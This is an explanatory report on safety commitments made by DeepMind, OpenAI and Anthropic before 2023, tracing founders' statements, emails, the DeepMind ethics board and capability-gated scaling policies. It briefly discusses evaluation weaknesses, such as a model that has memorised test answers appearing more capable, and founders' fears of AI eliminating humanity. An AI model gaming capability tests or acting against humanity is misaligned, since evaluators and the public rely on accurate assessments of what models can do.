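# Safety commitments at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic before 2023

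## The three laboratories and what a capability-gated policy is

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence. Between 2014 and 2022, each made promises about dangerous AI that were unusual for a technology company. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google on the condition that Google set up an ethics board. OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building human-level AI, and a year later it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages to watch for misuse. Anthropic incorporated as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

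Public and government attention to AI risk rose sharply after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within eighteen months all three laboratories had published policies that tie safeguards to what their models can do. Whether the founders' earlier promises were early versions of those policies depends on what the founders committed to and on what counts as a policy of this kind.

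### Founders, money and people

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had told a conference in San Francisco that August that he meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter later defined it more narrowly, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

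DeepMind's early investors included Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also helped found two institutes that study threats to human survival. According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of Hassabis and DeepMind, Thiel liked the company in 2010 partly because the bet was contrarian, but by late 2012 he had decided not to invest more. Money grew tight, and Hassabis disliked fundraising, though he had little enthusiasm for joining Google. Google bought the company in January 2014 without disclosing the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), an AFP report from the day after the news broke, put it at $400 million to $500 million; other reports of the time went as high as $650 million.

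OpenAI followed on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit, with Musk and Sam Altman, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as co-chairs. Its founding announcement listed Musk, Altman, Thiel, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services and Infosys among its donors, who had committed $1 billion in total (OpenAI, 2015). OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. Ilya Sutskever, a former Google research scientist, was research director (Fortune, 2015).

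Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy, and AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine colleagues left with them. Tallinn led the first funding round. Anthropic (2021) listed the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round, which raised $580 million in 2022.

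The three laboratories have overlapping funders and staff, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Musk and Thiel funded both DeepMind and OpenAI, Tallinn funded both DeepMind and Anthropic, and Anthropic's founding team came from OpenAI. Staff have continued to move between the companies. In June 2026 the Google engineer Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post that August and became DeepMind's chairman. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) adds that Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic.

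### The commitments in order

| Date | Laboratory | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | DeepMind | Google agrees to set up an ethics board when it buys the company | Condition of the sale |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Will encourage its researchers to publish and will share any patents | Founding announcement |
| April 2018 | OpenAI | Will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Charter |
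| February to November 2019 | OpenAI | Publishes GPT-2 in steps, the largest version last | Release decision |
| June 2020 | OpenAI | Offers GPT-3 through an interface that it controls and keeps the model itself | Release decision |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Becomes a public benefit corporation and plans a committee to elect some of its directors | Incorporation and investment documents |
| 2022 | Anthropic | Trains its first Claude model and holds it back from the public | Release decision |

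The last column matters as much as the third because the commitments differ in how binding they are. A condition of a sale can bind the buyer for years, while a release decision doesn't bind anyone the next time. It is a commitment only in the loose sense that it shows what a laboratory was willing to give up once. Anthropic's committee is somewhere between the two, because Anthropic wrote it into the investment documents for its first funding round, but the committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023.

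The laboratories later published policies under various names, and this report calls them all "scaling policies". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates the publication of its policy to 19 September 2023. That policy was the first, as AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?* also records. OpenAI published its policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

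### The four parts of a capability-gated policy

A capability-gated policy is a rule with four parts: a named capability, a threshold, a test that shows whether a model has crossed the threshold, and an action the developer must then take. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, summarizes it as a conditional in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

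METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, divides this kind of policy into different parts. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. "Limits" covers both the capability and the threshold, "evaluation" is the test, and "protections" and "response" make up the action. Accountability, meaning how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its word, is a matter of enforcement and is discussed below.

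Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory worries about one capability, that its models could break into computer networks without human help. It sets the threshold at success on 5 out of 20 fully updated practice networks. An outside security firm tests each new model on all 20 networks before release, and also during training whenever the laboratory has doubled the computing power used. If a model reaches the threshold, the required action is to withhold it until a hired team has tried for 30 days, and failed, to get it to attack anything. If the laboratory can't build safeguards that hold, it stops training larger models. Models below the threshold are released as usual.

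If a laboratory doesn't base its policy on capability, it needs to measure something else, and size is the obvious substitute. The policy might cover every model above a certain number of parameters. That rule would restrict a large, harmless model but not a small one that is very good at breaking into computer systems.

Without the threshold, the rule covers any model that is "dangerously good" at breaking into networks. If the security firm reports that the model broke into 7 of 20 networks, the head of security may call that dangerous, while the head of sales points to the 13 that held. Both can claim to be following the rule, so whoever has more power decides.

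Without the test, the document still gives the threshold of 5 out of 20, but nobody runs the practice networks, so the laboratory can cross the threshold without finding out. It also has a commercial reason not to check.

If the policy doesn't specify an action, the laboratory can receive the firm's result of 7 out of 20 and start selling the model the next morning without breaking a promise. Karnofsky points out a gap of this kind in Google DeepMind's first framework, which left the company to decide case by case which safeguards a given capability level called for.

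The test is the hardest of the four parts to supply, which affects how harshly to judge promises from before 2023. Karnofsky considers a model that might coach a novice through making a biological weapon. The ideal test, which nobody can run, would give one group of novices the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, and see who ends up with a weapon. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat channel and note where the advice helped most. The most common tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as sets of questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails an easy exam is probably no expert adviser, though one that passes may still be useless in a real laboratory.

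Testers who prompt a model badly may miss an ability that a more skilled user would find, and a model that has memorised the answers may seem to have an ability it lacks. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, meaning that the developer acts when tests suggest the dangerous capability is near, before it has clearly arrived.

If evaluation was still a very young field in 2024, a founder in 2014 could hardly have written a usable test into a contract. The lack of a test in an early commitment is therefore weak evidence about what its signatories wanted, but the lack of a condition is stronger evidence, because they could have written "if the system can do this, we will do that" even then.

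The invented rule has all four parts, but no one can compel the laboratory to follow it, and the laboratory could rewrite it just before a launch. Karnofsky allows for both voluntary adoption and enforcement by regulators. METR expects voluntary commitments to fall short and describes its scheme as a first step that does not replace regulation. It also suggests an escape clause for a developer that thinks rivals are about to do something worse. In some scenarios, that developer may continue if it has exhausted other means and tells its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe.

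A body can also have real power over a company without a capability gate to apply it to. Anthropic planned to give its committee the power to elect and remove directors, a strong power that does not depend on what any model can do. OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival is nearly the reverse, since it includes a condition but does not specify an outsider who could invoke it. Scoring the early commitments on a single scale from weak to strong would hide this difference.

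### Three claims that need different evidence

People who cite the early commitments often treat three claims as one: that the founders feared advanced AI early, that this fear pointed toward capability gates, and that it caused the later policies. One can accept the first and reject the other two.

Early fear of AI is the easiest to establish, since a dated statement from before the end of 2022 is enough. The statement is stronger evidence if the speaker had to give something up to make it, as might happen with a condition in a sale negotiation. Recollections from 2023 onward are weaker evidence, because by then founders had good reason to want to look far-sighted. OpenAI's founding announcement qualifies, since it describes the damage that human-level AI could do, "if built or used incorrectly", as hard to fathom.

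But OpenAI's proposed response to fears about AI in 2015 was a non-profit laboratory that published its work and shared its patents. Musk went further. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes him as saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". A capability gate would instead hold a powerful model back. Fear of AI is also compatible with other responses, including secrecy, a moratorium, state control, and a race to build it before somebody less scrupulous does.

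Showing that the founders' fear pointed toward capability-gated policies requires an early document or decision in which a level of capability changes what the laboratory must do. The four-part test helps because it allows for partial matches. Evidence against the link would be a commitment that applies equally to weak and strong models, or a founder who considered a conditional rule and rejected it. If companies whose founders had voiced no such fears also held models back, caution about releases is weak evidence of fear.

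A capability-gated policy is also not reliable evidence that a lab fears advanced AI. METR designed its version to appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry, since its restrictions apply only if the dangerous capability appears. A sceptic can sign such a policy and expect it to require little beyond the testing.

The causal claim needs the most evidence. Good evidence would be drafts, minutes or testimony from the people who wrote the scaling policies, tracing a provision back to an earlier commitment or to a founder's insistence. It would also help to know whether companies without worried founders ended up with the same kind of policy. Karnofsky reports that by 2024 sixteen companies had said they would set up frameworks in a similar spirit, which suggests that government and peer pressure can bring a company close to having such a policy,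 or at least to announcing one.

The founders' worries came before the policies but may not have led to them. The policies may instead have come from the surge of 2023, when governments began asking for them; the British government advocated "responsible capability scaling" by name. Or a small circle of researchers and donors could have produced both the worries and the policies. METR credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of responsible scaling policies, and Karnofsky with help on framing and language. Neither man founded any of the three laboratories, but both had connections to them. Christiano, for example, was one of the first five trustees of the trust that grew out of Anthropic's committee.

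The order of publication doesn't fit a simple causal story very well, because DeepMind, the oldest of the three laboratories, published its policy last and Anthropic, the youngest, published first. The objection is mild, since Anthropic's founders had brought their concerns with them from OpenAI and DeepMind had been part of Google for a decade. Still, how long a laboratory's founders had been worried evidently did not determine when it turned those worries into a policy.

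## What the founders said about AI risk before 2023

By the middle of 2016, founders or future founders of all three laboratories had written about their concerns about advanced AI. They disagreed about who should build it, and hardly any of them named a point at which a developer would have to behave differently. The few statements that did name one matter most for judging whether early fears pointed toward capability gates. The earliest is in a blog post that Sam Altman wrote nine months before he co-founded OpenAI.

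### Fear of advanced AI

In 2011, about a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg answered written questions from LessWrong, a community blog whose members were already discussing AI as a threat to humanity. He gave even odds that human-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked how likely a badly made AI was to cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

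Legg wanted much more money spent on the problem, but he thought the main obstacle was cultural, because few researchers expected human-level AI in their lifetimes. He also saw a danger in too much worry, saying that large companies and governments might start an arms race if they began to panic in secret.

Altman was blunter, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015). He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. He feared that a machine could get rid of people without hating them, because some other goal required resources they were using, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He allowed that humanity might have no way to survive this.

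By then a technology executive could write such things without seeming eccentric. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered Altman's follow-up post on 6 March, and the headline suggests the worry had become common in his circle.

In *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, a DeepMind podcast episode from spring 2022, Hassabis described a future of cured diseases and clean energy as very plausible. One of his biggest worries was how people would use AI on the way to AGI.

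Dario Amodei's best-known early contribution was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a technical paper he co-wrote while at Google. It was about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way. It set out research problems and included no call for developers to hold anything back. The paper is weaker evidence of fear of a catastrophe than Altman's post or Legg's interview, because an engineer with no interest in human extinction could have written it. One of Amodei's co-authors was Paul Christiano, who later helped design responsible scaling policies.

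### Who should control it

Founders who shared a fear of AI disagreed about who should control the technology. According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Hassabis believed that a single project had the best chance of building safe AI. He imagined elite scientists gathering in a secluded research centre to finish the work, as in the Manhattan Project. Altman also wanted a Manhattan Project for AI, but his reason was that Google already had DeepMind.

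Altman's reasoning became public after Musk sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects founders' emails that were released as court exhibits and others that OpenAI published itself. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. If somebody was going to build it anyway, he thought it would be good for a group other than Google to build it first. He suggested a non-profit that would hold the technology for the world, pay its researchers like start-up employees and support all regulation.

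A month later he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement" and that using AI for individual empowerment, which he called the "distributed version of the future", seemed safest. He proposed that a foundation own the technology and that a board of five decide how to use it when the proper use wasn't obvious. The board would be Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself.

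Altman took a similar position in public. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes him as wanting AI to be "freely available to everyone" rather than owned by a single overwhelmingly powerful entity. The private plan was less democratic, since five people would have decided the hard cases.

Critics raised a different concern, that spreading AI widely would multiply the chances of an accident even if it might protect people from a tyrant. Six days after OpenAI's launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) told a parable in which the authorities send every household instructions for a home-made atomic bomb so that no country can monopolize the weapon. The bomb usually explodes if its maker gets a detail wrong, and the world is destroyed within a week.

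By 2017 OpenAI's founders were worried about which of them would control AGI. They wanted to create a for-profit company because they needed far more computing power than donations seemed likely to buy. Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the equity, according to a message from Greg Brockman. He also wanted control at the start, though he expected the board to grow quickly and his share of the votes to fall to about a quarter. In late August Musk's associate Shivon Zilis told him that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever insisted on a firm agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI.

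On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". One of OpenAI's goals was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, so they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also had questions for Altman, including whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk answered within ten minutes that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

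This letter is good evidence that Sutskever and Brockman believed what they wrote, because sending it risked losing a major donor. According to OpenAI's figures in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), its non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Sutskever and Brockman also offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if that would persuade Musk to stay. Still, they were objecting to one person's power, and they proposed dividing it among several people regardless of what the company's models could do.

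### Proposals to act at a given level of capability

Altman made the earliest proposal for a capability gate in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, the post that Dataconomy reported in March 2015. He asked the US and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. Regulators would look for groups training such a system. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how the systems worked.

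Stricter safeguards would apply "beyond a certain checkpoint", where the law might require developers to work only on computers cut off from networks, have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.

Of the four parts of a capability-gated policy, Altman's proposal includes a fairly definite action and something close to a test, but no capability or threshold. He didn't say what a system at the checkpoint would be able to do. He also didn't say that the demonstrations for regulators would show whether a developer had reached the checkpoint, although that is the natural way to read the two ideas together. He admitted that his suggestions weren't nearly specific enough, and he expected the safeguards to help little except against accidental errors, because he thought people would always be the weak link.

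The other large difference from the later scaling policies is that Altman proposed a law that would apply to everybody. In March 2015 he didn't yet have a laboratory of his own. That autumn, while planning one, he proposed a simpler rule for it to Musk. The non-profit's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this requirement. Musk's reply objected to the corporate structure and didn't mention the rule.

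The bylaw comes closer than the blog post to a company restraining itself, and is a stronger idea than anything in OpenAI's founding announcement three weeks later, which stressed publication. But the board would have had no threshold or test for judging each case. The bylaw would also have applied only at release, so researchers could have kept building a dangerous system until then.

Sutskever addressed the same problem in a discussion of openness. On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance of Musk's sent him the Slate Star Codex essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarized the concern in the essay, which was that AI might improve very suddenly and that safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI. In that case, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware.

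He accepted the conclusion and wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk replied "Yup".

Here the laboratory's conduct does depend on a level of capability, though "closer" is very vague. The reservation was not wholly private. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a *Wired* fact-checker saying that OpenAI thought it best to give away its research for now, but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. The draft is evidence against any claim that OpenAI abandoned an unconditional promise of openness, though few members of the public would have known of it.

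In 2011, the LessWrong interviewer asked DeepMind's Legg what achievement would make him expect human-level AI within five years. He suggested a machine that learned a wide range of games from raw sensory input and carried its understanding from one game to another. This was a forecast, and he didn't propose that developers do anything when they reached that milestone.

Twelve years before the first scaling policy, Legg also thought it would be hard to make AI safe before building it, because researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it.

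Hassabis went further in a podcast episode that DeepMind released on 15 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. The presenter, Hannah Fry, asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause at any point, and he answered, "Potentially." He said he had always imagined that in the "grey zone" close to AGI, the best course might be to stop pushing performance and analyse the systems in minute detail, perhaps proving things about them mathematically. He wanted the world's best mathematicians to stop their other work and help. He had raised the idea with one of them, Terence Tao, without telling him the full plan.

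Earlier in the conversation, Hassabis had listed some signs of approaching AGI that he watched for: a system having a truly original idea, producing a scientific theory that held up, or choosing its own problem to solve. These could have become thresholds with a little work, but he didn't say that any of them would start the pause. He also didn't say whether DeepMind would pause if its rivals didn't.

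He said he wouldn't be very surprised if AGI arrived within a decade or two. Mathematical proofs about poorly understood systems might take much of that time, which is a reason to start work on them well before the grey zone.

| Date | Speaker | Condition | Test | Action | Who would be bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Altman | Development passes a "checkpoint" | Possibly demonstrations to regulators | Isolated computers, human approval of self-improvement, outside code review | All developers, by law |
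| November 2015 | Altman | Technology might endanger humanity | None beyond the board's judgement | Board must consent to release | OpenAI |
| January 2016 | Sutskever | AI is getting closer | None | Share less of the science | OpenAI |
| March 2022 | Hassabis | "Grey zone" near AGI | None | Stop raising performance and study the systems | Possibly DeepMind |

None of these proposals has a threshold that two people who disagreed could apply and get the same answer. But a founder who only wanted to distribute AI, or to build it first, had no need for such conditions, so the proposals are evidence that some of the founders' fear led them to favor conditions for going ahead. That evidence is limited to four remarks in seven years, two of them from Altman.

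Altman thanked Holden Karnofsky and "especially" Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts of his post. Karnofsky later helped develop if-then commitments, and Amodei's company published the first scaling policy. This fits the suggestion that a small circle of researchers and donors produced both the worries and the policies, but it doesn't show that either man thought of the checkpoint, agreed with it or had it in mind eight years later.

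### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure in December 2020, it said his new project would probably focus less on product development and more on research. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amodei and the colleagues who also left had disagreed with OpenAI about its direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Their departure would have been a sacrifice for the sake of restraint if they left because OpenAI was handling powerful models carelessly, but these accounts do not clearly establish that reason.

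In interviews since 2023, Amodei has explained why he and others left OpenAI. He says they were convinced that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scaling alone wouldn't make them safe. He has denied that the Microsoft deal or commercialization as such drove them out, noting that he worked on commercializing GPT-3. He says it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when he could pursue his own with people he trusted.

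OpenAI's account of the split was a polite farewell notice, and Amodei gave his when he had a rival company to promote. The two accounts are compatible, and safety plausibly played a large part in the split. But neither account includes an example of a capability that OpenAI's models had reached and that should have triggered a different response. The departing staff gave up jobs at a leading laboratory, which is some evidence that they took safety seriously, but they left to found a competitor that investors soon valued highly.

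### Whether the founders meant it

A more suspicious reading is that talk of danger helped the founders hire, raise money and gain control, whether or not they believed it. Several emails in *OpenAI Email Archives* support this reading. Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Sutskever's email on openness defended sharing everything in the short term "for recruitment purposes". In a January 2018 strategy email, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool.

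On the day OpenAI launched, as DeepMind prepared counter-offers, Altman told Musk that the new team felt great and was saying that DeepMind's offers unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. An hour earlier he had asked Musk about raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so he evidently wasn't relying on the mission alone.

In September 2017 Zilis told Musk that "Holden", presumably Karnofsky, was annoyed by the plan for a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman had mentioned $100 million, but nobody had committed to it.

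In June 2015 Altman suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way, then releasing it with a message about the constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support it by then. Musk said that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and later asked for majority ownership of OpenAI's for-profit company.

Altman's private emails of May and June 2015 are not necessarily more honest than the founders' public statements. He was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and whom he wanted as a backer, so the emails were also a sales pitch.

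Altman's blog posts came before that pitch. A commenter on *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a later repost on LessWrong, considers them an honest statement of his views because he had no financial or reputational stake in AGI at the time. This is somewhat persuasive, but Altman sent the email proposing a new laboratory less than three months after the post on regulation. He may have written the posts to build support for the proposal. It seems more likely that he was both worried and ambitious, since somebody who only wanted to start an AI company would have had little reason to ask every government to regulate AI.

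Legg's case is harder to explain as salesmanship. He told TIME that he used to talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and what risks it posed, and that many of them found this "completely bonkers". Such talk would make it harder to fill posts quickly, though it may help to find people who believe in the project. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, recalled that her conversations with him left her worried about her children's future. Both were speaking in 2023, after such worries had become respectable, but Legg had already expressed the same views in the 2011 interview.

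The founders' reply to the suspicious reading is that a careful developer needs to hire, raise money and hold a leading position. The core of this argument is in Altman's email of May 2015. If nobody can stop AI, the people who take the danger seriously should be among those who build it, and they can't do that without the best researchers. Musk made a similar argument in April 2016, after a journalist's assistant told him that Mark Zuckerberg had called his fears hysterical. He wrote that powerful technologies can do both good and harm, so it was wise to be cautious and to make sure that no one company or person controlled AI, and that this was why they had created OpenAI.

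The reply is coherent, and it explains why a frightened person might start an AI company. But a founder can use it to justify almost anything that makes the company stronger, including the race that Legg had warned about. Sutskever and Brockman admitted to something similar in their letter of September 2017, writing that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from raising the question of control. They were probably sincere about the danger, since they admitted this to their partners, but the letter also shows how money can push that concern aside.

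The emails became public during a fight between Musk and OpenAI over profit and control, and each side had reasons to choose messages that helped its case. Fortune reported that OpenAI's selection was meant to show that Musk had endorsed raising large sums. Remarks about danger in such a selection are more credible because they had largely little to do with its purpose. But the selection could also easily leave out a dull exchange about tests and thresholds, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the founders never discussed them.

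The September 2017 letter, about who would control AGI, involved a greater sacrifice for its writers than any other statement here. The conditional proposals required little of the founders when they made them. Altman had no laboratory in March 2015, Sutskever proposed secrecy only for later, and Hassabis said only that a pause was possible.

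## DeepMind's sale to Google and the search for independent oversight, 2014 to 2021

DeepMind's founders spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale of their company. Because they could still refuse to sell, they had a chance to secure contractual promises about dangerous AI. They obtained an ethics board, a bar on military uses and an agreement about who would control AGI. The AGI agreement is one of the three laboratories' earliest commitments that depended on what an AI system could do.

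The terms of the 2014 sale didn't satisfy DeepMind's founders for long. They spent years seeking an independent body that could overrule Google, until Google ended the talks in April 2021.

### What Google agreed to

Google and DeepMind haven't published the contract, so outsiders know its terms from leaks and from later remarks by people close to the sale. The best-documented term is the ethics board. In *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, published by the technology news site The Information on 26 January, Efrati (2014) cited two people familiar with the deal who said Google would set up a board to ensure that nobody abused DeepMind's technology. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* also described the board as a reported condition of the sale, though its writer didn't know what that meant. The Guardian's *Whatever happened to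 the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (January 2017) reported that senior DeepMind staff had later confirmed that the board existed.

Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, told The Guardian that Google's offer wasn't the best financially. He said DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board, though he didn't know the details of the negotiations. If he is right, the founders accepted less money in exchange for oversight, which is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say in interviews. But Google also offered computing power, steady funding and the sympathy of its co-founder Larry Page, who once said he had built Google solely to found an AI company. The founders might have accepted a lower price for those reasons alone.

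Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) writes that money was growing tight, whereas Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games. If money was running out, DeepMind took a greater risk by insisting on conditions.

The bar on military uses is known mainly from accounts given years later. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, from April 2025, says that Hassabis, when he joined Google, extracted a pledge that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. The terms reportedly covered surveillance as well. The condition would apply regardless of capability, to a crude image classifier in a drone as much as to a superhuman battle planner. It therefore shows that the founders worried about who would use their technology, but it is little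 evidence of whether they thought in terms of capability thresholds.

Nobody outside the companies seems to have known about the third term until 2019, when Hodson described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in The Economist's magazine *1843*. According to a person familiar with the transaction, senior barristers in London drafted it and both companies signed it in the year before the sale. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, "whenever it may be created". The wider arrangement also prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property.

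DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. It did not deny the account, and the source, who mentioned barristers and a document's title, had probably seen some documentation. Still, the account is one anonymous person's description of a contract whose effect depends heavily on its wording.

### Who decides that AGI exists

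The clause that Hodson describes has two of the four parts of a capability-gated policy. It names a capability, AGI, and prescribes an action, that the Ethics Board takes control. It has no test, and no threshold beyond the word "AGI" itself.

Suppose that DeepMind builds a system that can do the work of a good accountant, lawyer or programmer, but can't learn an unfamiliar job without months of retraining. Google wants to sell it. DeepMind's founders say that the system is AGI and that the board now controls it. Google's lawyers point to the many jobs it can't do. Google has a commercial reason to delay recognizing any system as AGI, perhaps forever, while the founders have a reason to declare AGI early, because doing so takes control of the technology away from Google.

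The board could settle the dispute, but it would then be deciding how much power it had. A second source, close to both companies, told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. A judge could settle the dispute instead, but would have to rely on expert witnesses from a field whose researchers, as Legg had noted, didn't agree on what intelligence was.

Even without a usable test, the companies could have agreed to let either side ask a panel of outside scientists to rule on a dispute. Commercial contracts often name an independent expert to settle technical disagreements. Hodson describes no such procedure, but if the contract had one, it was a much better capability gate than it appears.

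It is also unclear what the board would control. "Core AGI technology" could mean a finished AGI, or it could include the algorithms that lead to one, which DeepMind might develop many years earlier. On the broader reading, the board would have had a claim on some of DeepMind's research from the start, and it would matter less who declared AGI. But the clause would then hardly be a capability gate, because the board's power would depend on the type of research rather than on how capable a system had become.

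The action changes only who decides, whereas later scaling policies typically require certain safeguards before a developer can continue. The board could lock an AGI away, publish it or license it to Google the next day. This is sensible if nobody can predict which safeguards a future system will need, but it makes the outcome depend almost entirely on who the board members are.

With three founders among the members, the clause would have returned at least some control to the people who had just sold the company. It is therefore consistent with both a fear of AGI and a wish to be in charge of it. OpenAI's founders had both motives when they quarrelled over control in 2017.

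In principle, a contract binds a company more tightly than a voluntary policy. Hodson's source considered the board solid legal backing for DeepMind, not a cosmetic concession. But one party to the contract owned the other. A sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors, and new directors could agree to amend the contract or decline to sue the owner. Personal rights under the contract would have protected the founders better.

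Hodson points out that the founders had other kinds of leverage. Many researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and might have followed him out, perhaps to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google favourable publicity, especially when its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. But Google had leverage over the founders too. They were due to receive their full compensation about five years after the sale, and a source close to the company said that Alphabet, the parent company Google created in 2015, had pushed the date back by two years.

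DeepMind's founders went on asking for independence for years after the sale, which is puzzling if DeepMind had secure legal control of any future AGI. They may have doubted that they could enforce the agreement. Or they may have realised that it would have no effect until AGI arrived, and that Google could absorb DeepMind in the meantime.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. No other meeting of the board has come to light.

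The founders' emails from that year suggest why the board went no further. Musk, who hosted the meeting, was already discussing a rival laboratory with Sam Altman. Four months after the meeting they launched OpenAI, with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, among its donors. DeepMind could hardly go on telling overseers who were backing a competitor what it was building.

Experts often have a stake in the technology they are asked to oversee. This problem was worse in 2015 because so few people both understood AI and took its dangers seriously. Those who did were likely to be investing in it or thinking of starting a laboratory, and people without such interests needed a long education before they could oversee it.

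At a press conference in January 2016, The Guardian asked Hassabis about the board. He said that DeepMind had convened it and that it was "progressing very well". He added that its purpose for the time being was to bring its members up to speed, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened. The board had met five months earlier but apparently never met again, which is hard to reconcile with "progressing very well".

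The Guardian had repeatedly asked who was on the board, what it discussed and whether it had officially met. This was the only answer it got on the record in three years. When it asked whether Hassabis's remark still stood, a spokesperson replied that DeepMind needed independent experts from outside AI and that preparing them took a long time. By then Lucid.AI, a much smaller company in Texas, had a six-person ethics board with named members, so secrecy was avoidable.

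Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, defended the delay. He said the board was meant for long-term issues, so doing the job well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. He also couldn't think of another small group that had set up a way to oversee how its large buyer used its inventions. His praise for the idea seems fair, but three years after the sale the board was still learning the subject, so it wasn't overseeing anything, and outsiders had no way to find out that it had stopped meeting.

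### A public panel without power

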